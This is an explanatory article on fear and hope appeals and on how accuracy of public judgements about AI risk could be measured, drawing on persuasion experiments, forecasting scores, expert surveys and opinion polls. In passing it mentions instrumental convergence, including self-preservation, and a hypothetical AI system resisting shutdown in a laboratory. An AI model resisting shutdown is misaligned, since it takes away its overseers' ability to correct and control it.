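# Fear appeals, hope appeals and the accuracy of judgements about AI risk

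## What fear appeals and hope appeals are

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger to move people towards a recommended response, such as a poster that shows a diseased lung and urges smokers to quit. A hope appeal stresses a possible good outcome and how people can reach it. Health campaigns, advertisers and politicians use both. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals since the early 1950s, while the theory of hope appeals dates only from about 2010.

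People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose whether to frighten their audience, encourage it, or set out the facts without trying to stir emotion. Researchers know a good deal about how emotional messages change people's attitudes and intentions, but much less about whether such messages give people a more accurate idea of the danger.

"AI risk" covers several kinds of danger. Some are economic, such as the loss of jobs to automation. Others come from misuse, when people use AI to spread false information or attack computer networks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of its operators and they cannot stop it. The most extreme is existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The public does not give these equal attention. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the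 fears and hopes of 330 US adults, a sample representative by age, sex, ethnicity and political views. Participants mentioned reduced employment 144 times, irresponsible use by countries or businesses 66 times, misinformation 55 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times. Their most common hopes were better social services such as medicine (74) and relief from repetitive tasks (65). Someone who warns about jobs is probably repeating a worry that much of the audience already has, whereas someone who warns about loss of control may have to explain the idea before it can frighten anyone.

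### The parts of an appeal

*Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (Shen and Dillard, 2014) divides a fear appeal into a threat component and an action component. The threat component covers how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach the reader. The action component covers response efficacy, the belief that a recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. Most AI risks cannot be reduced by one reader alone, so they also call for collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together, for instance through government, can reduce the danger. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* gives the usual template for a fear appeal: if you do not do what we recommend, something very bad will happen.

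Threat is a property of the message and fear is a state of the reader, so a message can contain a threat without frightening anyone. Shen and Dillard cite a study of public service announcements about HIV in which only two thirds of the fear appeals frightened people. Nearly all of them (97%) changed at least two emotions, and three quarters changed three or more. Only 71 of the 248 samples gathered in *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) came with a direct measure of fear. Dolores Albarracín, a psychologist on that team, explained in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that the experimenters compared groups who saw more or less frightening content, and did not necessarily compare frightened people with calm ones.

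Hope appeals also have two parts. Worthington's *Hope Appeals* explains them using Persuasive Hope Theory, which the communication researcher A. E. Chadwick developed. The writer first describes an opportunity instead of a threat, and readers judge whether the outcome matters to them, fits their goals, is possible and would make the future better. The writer then argues for response efficacy and self-efficacy, as in a fear appeal. Worthington notes that the theory is new and that several of its claims still need testing. Hope appeals can also go beyond the evidence as easily as fear appeals can. One of Chadwick's sample messages about climate change promised readers that "Our summers will be beautiful and mild" if they helped to protect the climate.

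Fear appeals and hope appeals overlap because both need a remedy. Nabi and Myrick (2019), in *Uplifting Fear Appeals*, argue that the threat part of a fear appeal goes with fear while the efficacy part probably goes with a different emotion, and they examine the role of hope. *Hope in the Depths of Despair* studied how hope arises during a frightening message. In its online experiment, participants read first about genital warts and the virus that causes them (HPV), and then about the effectiveness of the vaccine. A mixed appeal gives both the danger and the good outcome enough weight to arouse both fear and hope, and differs only in degree from a fear appeal with a strong remedy.

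A facts-only message gives the danger, its likelihood and the available remedies, without wording chosen for its emotional effect. It may still frighten people. A patient may be terrified when a doctor calmly reads out survival rates, even though the doctor is not making a fear appeal.

### One warning, written twice

Here is a facts-only message. The panel, its figures and the bill are invented for the example.

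> A panel of specialists estimates a one in twenty chance that, within ten years, an AI system will cause a major accident after its operators lose control of it. The panel estimates that requiring outside inspectors to test AI systems before release would cut the chance to one in forty. No law requires such tests now, but a bill before the legislature would.

A writer who wants to frighten people could turn it into this:

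> Within ten years, an AI system could escape its operators' control and cause a disaster. Specialists put the chance at one in twenty. Would you put your children on a plane with those odds? If the law does not change, your family will live with twice the danger it needs to. Write to your representative today and ask them to vote for the testing bill.

And a writer who wants to encourage them could turn it into this:

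> We can build powerful AI and keep it under control. Specialists give us a nineteen in twenty chance of getting through the next ten years without a major accident, and we can do better still. Tests by outside inspectors would cut the remaining danger in half, and a bill that requires them is already before the legislature. Write to your representative today and ask them to vote for it.

The estimate, the benefit of testing and the request are the same in both versions. One in twenty and nineteen in twenty express the same judgement, and a danger "twice as great as it needs to be" is the same danger that tests would cut "in half". The versions differ in which of the two odds they give and in what surrounds them. The aeroplane adds no information about AI, but it will probably affect a parent more than any of the figures. Neither writer has misreported the panel, yet two people who read different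 versions could form quite different ideas of how dangerous AI is.

An experimenter who tested these versions against each other could not tell which change made the difference, because several things vary at once. This is a common weakness in the field. *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) criticises researchers who compare versions of a message for paying too little attention to exactly what varies between them. Real experiments compare similar versions. In a 1965 experiment summarised in Florida International University's *Fear Appeals*, Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller wrote two messages about fallout shelters with the same basic content, but included thirteen statements about injury or death in the family in the frightening one. That version changed attitudes more, but only when it came from a speaker with high credibility.

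### Four outcomes that readers confuse

Suppose a woman who thought the chance of an AI accident was one in a hundred reads the frightening version and now thinks it is one in five. Her belief has moved in the direction the writer wanted, but if the panel is right it has become less accurate, because she was four percentage points too low and is now fifteen too high. She may tell a pollster that she supports the testing bill, which is policy support. Writing the letter, or giving money to a group that campaigns for the bill, would be costly action, meaning anything that takes money, time or effort.

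Any of these can change without the others. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues used images of sick children to make the risks of refusing vaccines more vivid, but this fear appeal increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism, making people's beliefs less accurate.

The gap between approval and action is better documented. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and behavior*, tested messages about tetanus injections. Fear made people more favourable towards the injections and strengthened their stated intention to get one. Strong fear led to no more injections than mild fear, although some arousal was necessary. People who received a specific plan for getting the injection were more likely to get it. Stuteville (1970), in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*,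 described the experiment as showing that strong fear was more successful in persuading students to take the injections, which confuses intention with action. The 2024 review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, but researchers measured behaviour in only one of them. In that study, a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without.

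### How researchers measure the effect of a message

People who seek out alarming articles about AI are probably worried already, so comparing them with everyone else would reveal little about the articles' effects. A randomised message experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to messages at random. A control group reads nothing or something neutral. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read, so if their answers afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

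Experiments use different questions and scales, so researchers convert the result into a standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers:

d = (average of the message group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average. If the control group averages 50 on a 100-point scale of support for a testing law, the message group averages 55 and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2.

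When answers follow a bell curve, half of the control group lies above that group's average. At d = 0.2, about 58% of the people who saw the message lie above the control group's average. At d = 0.29, the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals, mostly on health, about 61% do. An effect of this size is real but modest, and the two groups still overlap heavily.

The central difficulty in applying this research to AI is that nearly all of it measures persuasion and very little measures accuracy. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a fear appeal as effective when it produced more persuasion than the comparison condition. They gave an effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviours a positive d whenever the audience moved in the message's direction, whether or not the message was true. A message that exaggerated a danger to twice its true size would score well if readers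 believed it.

In health campaigns this is often harmless, since the advice to get vaccinated or wear a seat belt is usually good and people who follow it benefit. AI is a harder case because specialists disagree widely about how large the dangers are, so nobody can assume that making people more or less worried brings their beliefs closer to the facts. To test whether it does, an experimenter would need a standard of accuracy, such as calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

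### The dental hygiene experiment of 1953

The field began with an experiment on dental hygiene. For *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) wrote three versions of a 15-minute illustrated talk, with the same information about tooth decay and the same advice on brushing. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body, the moderate version described the same dangers more factually, and the minimal version hardly mentioned them. The same speaker recorded all three. The subjects were 200 high-school students in Connecticut, including a control group that heard a talk about the human eye (Boster and Mongeau, 1984, *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*). The students answered questionnaires a week before the talk, straight after it and a week later. All three versions taught the facts equally well. The students who heard the strong version found it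 more interesting but also disliked it more, and they made no significant change in how they cared for their teeth. Those who heard the minimal version followed the advice most, and a week later they were also the most resistant to a message that contradicted the talk.

Janis and Feshbach had politics in mind as well as dentistry. The opening paragraph of their paper mentions political groups that play up the threat of war or totalitarianism. Their result conflicted with the assumption that more fear brings more compliance, and later experiments did not settle the matter. Boster and Mongeau found that the more frightening message worked better in some experiments, worse in others, and no differently in the rest.

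Janis and Feshbach proposed that strong fear, if the advice does not relieve it, gives people a motive to ignore the threat or play it down. *A Review of Studies on Fear-Arousing Communications* (Fukada, 1985) recounts that they began with three hypotheses. They dropped the idea that frightened students had stopped paying attention, because those students had learned as much as the others. They also dropped the idea that the students had turned against the speaker, because the complaints came with praise. They had no direct evidence for the remaining hypothesis, avoidance, but adopted it as the likeliest explanation. Stuteville offered the simpler explanation that high-school students know neglected teeth rarely lead to the horrors the talk described, and that people tend to reject a message that contradicts what they know. The experiment could not separate these explanations, because the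 most frightening talk may also have been the least believable.

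## Deciding what an accurate judgement of AI risk would be

Dentists can count how many people with neglected teeth suffer the damage described in Janis and Feshbach's strong talk, so anyone could have checked whether the students it frightened judged the danger accurately. There are no AI catastrophes to count yet. Researchers therefore have to choose a standard of accuracy before they can test whether a message made people's judgements of AI risk more accurate, and the same message can improve accuracy by one standard and reduce it by another.

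### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Weather forecasters met a simpler form of this problem. They had argued for more than half a century about how to grade a forecast when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that carries Brier's name. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

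N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. On one shared set of questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a score of 0.145 for the median forecast of the public and 0.111 for the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Comparing scores from different sets of questions means little. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive.

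The score measures both calibration and discrimination. When a well-calibrated person calls things 30% likely, about 30% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the forecasts do not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

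Now suppose a reader answers ten questions about what will go wrong with AI in the coming year and gives 30% to each. After a frightening message the reader gives 60% to each. These are the Brier scores:

| What happens | Before the message (30%) | After the message (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the ten come true | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Six of the ten come true | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The top left figure is the average of ten squared errors. The three events that happened contribute (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 each and the seven that did not contribute (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 each, which gives a total of 2.10 and an average of 0.21. The same shift in belief makes the reader less accurate in one world and more accurate in the other, so an experimenter who knows only that the answers rose from 30% to 60% cannot tell whether accuracy improved.

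When someone gives the same probability p to every question and a share b of the events come true, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first part is the calibration error. The second depends only on how events turn out, so the message cannot change it. If three events come true, the second part is 0.21 before and after the message, and the message adds a calibration error of 0.3², or 0.09. Discrimination would lower the score, but this reader gives every question the same answer and so has none.

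A second reader also averages 30%, but gives 50% to five of the questions and 10% to the other five. If three events come true, all from the first five, this reader scores 0.13. A message that adds 30 points to every answer worsens the score to 0.22, but the reader still rates the likelier events 40 points above the others. Zhu and Ebert, who write about checking weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always repair calibration but can never improve the ability to separate cases. Similarly, a message that raises or lowers all of someone's worries together may happen to correct the average, but it doesn't help them see which AI dangers are likelier than others. To do that, a writer has to tell them something that bears on the difference.

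### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Suppose one person puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 20%. If humanity is still here in 2100, their squared errors will be 0.0001 and 0.04, so the first forecast will score better, and a forecast of 0% would score better still. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Any scores that people survive to calculate will therefore favour the lowest estimate, even if the true chance was 20%. A permanent loss of control might leave survivors who could score the forecasts, but by then the scores would be of no use.

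Calibration also needs many cases. To find out whether someone's 20% forecasts are well calibrated, a researcher collects a large number of them and checks whether about a fifth come true. This can't be done for a catastrophe that affects all of humanity, because there is only one human species. Asking about a nearer date doesn't help when the probabilities are small, since forecasts of 0.1% and 1% for a catastrophe by 2030 would score almost equally well if none occurred. A researcher would need hundreds of comparable worlds to tell which forecast was better.

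### Questions that will have answers soon

The nearest thing to a real score comes from questions about AI that resolve within months or a few years. An experimenter can put them to readers before and after a message, wait for the answers, and calculate Brier scores, where lower is better. Specialists can do badly on such questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2030. The most confident quarter of experts said 50% or more, and the least confident quarter said 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*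 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave only 60% even for 2040. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, was proved with AI. An expert who said 50% on the 2030 question therefore scores 0.25, and one who said 10% scores 0.81.

Doing well on short-range questions is weak evidence of good judgement about the long run. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted both near and distant events, and by mid-2025 there were answers to 38 of its 172 questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and domain experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about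 equally accurate. The correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of long-run risk was close to zero. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, an essay on attempts to combine these estimates, cites a literature review that found no good data on whether short-range skill carries over to long ranges.

Answering near-term questions may also do little to settle the main dispute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people, some sceptical and some concerned about the danger, looked for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best short-term questions would have closed only about one point of a 20-point gap.

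### Tests that do not have to wait

Experimenters can score factual knowledge immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites FBI figures for losses from cyber-enabled crime, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025 against $10.3 billion in 2022, and experimenters can test whether readers of a message about AI and fraud know roughly what those figures are. A message that leaves people believing more falsehoods is bad whatever the true risk is. But people who know the same facts can still give very different estimates of the risk, because the facts alone do not determine a probability.

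The choice of which facts to test can also favour one side. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas, which Field takes as a reason to teach AI experts safety concepts. However, the most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about machine learning. A quiz on AI safety theory would therefore make the worried experts look better informed, while a quiz on statistics would favour the unworried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship, so people who were already worried may have gone on to study AI safety.

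An experimenter can check whether someone's estimates are coherent using only the rules of probability, without any facts about AI. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years cannot exceed the chance within fifty, because the fifty years include the ten. Similarly, the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control of AI cannot exceed the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind. If a frightening message about the next decade pushes someone's ten-year estimate above their fifty-year one, it has introduced an error, whatever the true risk is.

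Experts have trouble with this test as well. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do all occupations. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. They also asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Of those asked about any AI advance, 47% put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked only about human inability to control AI, a narrower event. Different people answered each version, so chance could explain that four-point gap, but it could not easily explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts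 for tasks and occupations.

Coherence rules out some sets of answers but doesn't show which of the remaining sets is accurate. Someone who answers 0% to every question about the risk is coherent, and so is someone who answers 90% for the next ten years and 95% for the next fifty.

A researcher can also test whether people respond more to strong evidence than to weak. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives the right size of the response:

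odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of seeing it if it is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A test result that is three times as likely if the danger is real should raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Hearing an actor read a warning the reader has already seen, in a graver voice, should leave the estimate at 10%, because the performance is equally likely whether or not the danger is real. A reader who moves to 25% in both cases has responded to the alarm and not to the evidence. Checking whether readers change their estimates as much as the evidence warrants does not require knowing the true risk, and a message cannot do well on this measure by frightening everyone equally.

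The measure's weakness is that somebody must decide how strong the evidence is. Field found two clusters of experts, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. If an AI system resisted shutdown in a laboratory, the second cluster would probably give the result much more weight than the first. The measure also doesn't account for a bad starting point. A reader who begins at 0.01% and triples the odds, as the rule requires, ends at about 0.03%, which may still be far too low.

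### How far apart the experts are

Comparing readers with experts avoids most of these complications, provided the experts roughly agree. Grace and colleagues' survey is the largest source on AI researchers' views. Among the 1,321 who gave a probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The researchers answered in autumn 2023, before most of the systems now in use existed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey described the results of a 2024 round as still to come.

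The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent. Its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers the pace of progress and does not estimate the risk of catastrophe. The institute asked when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert's forecast was 2050 if the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of later than 2065.

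The panel's estimates of danger depend on the pace of AI progress. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the figures for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

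Two other groups gave much higher numbers, partly because they answered different questions. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Its 272 experts judged how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause catastrophic harm. One million deaths or $100 billion in losses would be enough to count as catastrophic.

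| Who answered | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment through AI, no date | Median 5%; middle 90% from 0% to 70% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | Median 25%; middle half from 14% to 50% |
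| Delphi panel (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | Catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, 2025–2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The Delphi figure does not estimate the same thing as the others, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than the end of humanity. According to a footnote in the study, its numbers "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

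Individual specialists' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%. Field attributes the first to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the second to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The time frames and conditions differ here too. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic at more than 10% within a decade, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. A journalist who printed these three numbers without their time frames and conditions would mislead readers, even though each number was correct.

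### Whether closeness to the median is accuracy

Suppose a message raises a reader's estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from 5% to 20%. The reader's error grows from zero to 15 percentage points if the benchmark is the median AI researcher's estimate of 5%, but shrinks from 20 points to five if it is the median safety leader's estimate of 25%. The experimenter's choice of benchmark therefore determines whether the message counts as informing or misleading the reader.

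There is still a good case for using a median, because when many people guess with some knowledge, their errors partly cancel. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But errors cancel only when they point in different directions. On the tournament's four AI benchmarks, the specialists' and the superforecasters' forecasts were both too low, so no average of the two would have been accurate. Discussion didn't resolve their disagreement about long-run dangers either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

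Each group also has a weakness. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting. Superforecasters have the better general record but underestimated AI progress more. The safety leaders have probably thought hardest about the question, but people join that group because they are worried. Commenters on their survey objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views, and one of the organisers accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. Grace and colleagues met the same problem on a smaller scale. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median estimate of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. The extra thought may have made their estimates more accurate, or they may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

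Sometimes the number is barely an estimate. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory, while people outside hear it as they would hear odds on a plane crash. Kauk put Grace and colleagues' question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written, including published surveys. Someone who asks a chatbot how dangerous AI is may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

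For extinction, it is therefore honest to describe a judgement as agreeing with a named panel, but not as accurate. Using the range of expert opinion instead of the median avoids the arbitrary choice of a single number, but with a range from 0% to 70%, almost any reader would count as accurate.

Calling a judgement accurate is easier to justify when groups with different strengths give similar answers and events can eventually settle the question. In 2026 the institute asked its panel for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. A message that moved the public towards 60% would probably have made people more accurate, although the outcome of one event would be only weak evidence of that.

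## Measuring what people believe before they see a message

The public rated a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 as much less likely than the experts did, so a frightening message that raised the public's estimate somewhat would probably have made that estimate more accurate. The same message would have made it less accurate if the public had started well above the experts.

Suppose a message raises someone's estimate from p to p + m, and t is the benchmark. The person ends up closer to the benchmark only if

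p + m/2 < t

If the benchmark for the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment is the median AI researcher's estimate of 5%, someone who starts at 1% becomes more accurate with any rise smaller than eight points, while someone who starts at 5% or more becomes less accurate with any rise at all. An audience's average estimate can hide this difference. If half of an audience puts the risk at 0% and half at 10%, the average matches the benchmark, but a message that raises everyone's estimate by four points makes the first half more accurate and the second half less accurate. A writer therefore needs to know the spread of beliefs as well as the average.

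Most pollsters ask whether people are "concerned" about something or find it "likely", rather than asking for a probability, so a writer has to infer what people believe from those answers.

### Why the figures run from 9% to 73%

Polls on whether AI could end humanity give very different results. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023, and Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of over 2,000 adults for the news outlet Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 September 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked awareness of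 the danger since December 2022 and surveys 300 people in the US.

| Poll | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least "moderately likely" | 9% |
| The same | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, summer 2026 | Names AI, unprompted, among three events that could cause extinction within 100 years | 34% |
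| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" is very or somewhat likely to come true at some point | 53% |
| Politico, September 2026 (Landymore) | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About 66% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the spread between these polls probably comes from differences in the questions, though opinion may also have shifted. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely can still be concerned that it "could potentially" happen. Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" may express how probable people think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When its researchers asked about worry in daily life, 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

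The time limit in the question also affects the answers. Rethink Priorities' figure more than doubled when the period was 50 years instead of 10. In the same month YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,000 citizens how likely AI was to end the human race, without giving a date, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Some of them may have had the distant future in mind.

The Observatory's question does not suggest AI to respondents. Its researchers count answers such as "robots" or "computers" as mentions of AI, but not "technology". This measures whether AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction, not how probable people think that is. Someone who considers extinction almost impossible can still put AI third on the list.

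### How questions and scales distort answers

Pollsters can test wording by giving different versions of a question to random groups. YouGov did this in 2023 with a proposed six-month pause on some AI development, and the wording made little difference. Support was 57% with no arguments given, 61% when the question cited technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply.

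Naming a danger seems to matter more. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% of its respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When it then asked the same people about specific causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 46% about AI and 25% about an alien invasion. More people were concerned about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending at all, which is incoherent. The 25% for an alien invasion is a rough baseline, since part of the 46% for AI probably reflects a readiness to express concern about anything a pollster mentions.

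In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. At least 24% must therefore have called both predictions likely, although they contradict each other. The question had no "not sure" option. On two neighbouring questions that had one, 13% and 17% chose it, so some of the people who called human destruction "somewhat likely" may have had no opinion.

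The way a survey describes AI can also affect the answers. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Its researchers suspect that Monmouth's description made people imagine a hostile machine, but their own survey also offered a finer range of answers, which may have drawn people away from the neutral option.

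Verbal scales are worst at small probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% may both tick "not very likely", although the second thinks the event is a hundred times as likely. Asking for a percentage creates a different problem, because near zero there is much more room for error upwards than downwards. Suppose 95 people in 100 believe the risk is 0.1%, and the other five answer 50% because they don't know or aren't paying attention. The average is then 2.6%, which is 26 times what nearly everyone believes, while the median is still 0.1%. The Observatory reports that some of its participants plainly don't take its questions seriously.

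Even people who have thought hard about AI risk can doubt their own estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

### Fear of AI, use of AI and other worries

People can think a catastrophe is likely without treating it as urgent. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely and did not name AI. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 4% of respondents picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

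Chapman University's annual survey of fears seems to point the other way. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that fear of AI ranked above fear of a loved one falling seriously ill. But none of the AI fears in the top ten was about extinction. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, with corrupt government officials first, as in every year. The survey also measures how much each item frightens people, whereas Jain's poll made voters choose between problems.

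Worry about AI has grown along with its use. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, described in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

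Whether heavy users of AI worry about it more than other people depends on the question asked. The Chapman researchers found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, but YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of people who never used it. Frequent users may like the technology and also have heard more about its possible dangers, but they don't necessarily know more about it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users averaged 49% correct and the whole sample 48%, roughly what tossing a coin would achieve, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. A writer should therefore not assume that regular users start out better informed.

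### What has changed since 2023

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 version of the question described AI differently (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the often-quoted rise from 37% in 2021 doesn't compare answers to the same question.

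Between 2023 and 2026 the total stayed flat, but the concerned share rose from 42% to 55% among people under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Concern about extinction fell and then rose again. YouGov recorded 46% in April 2023. MarketingProfs gives YouGov's figure for late 2024 as 36%, and YouGov (2025) reports 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

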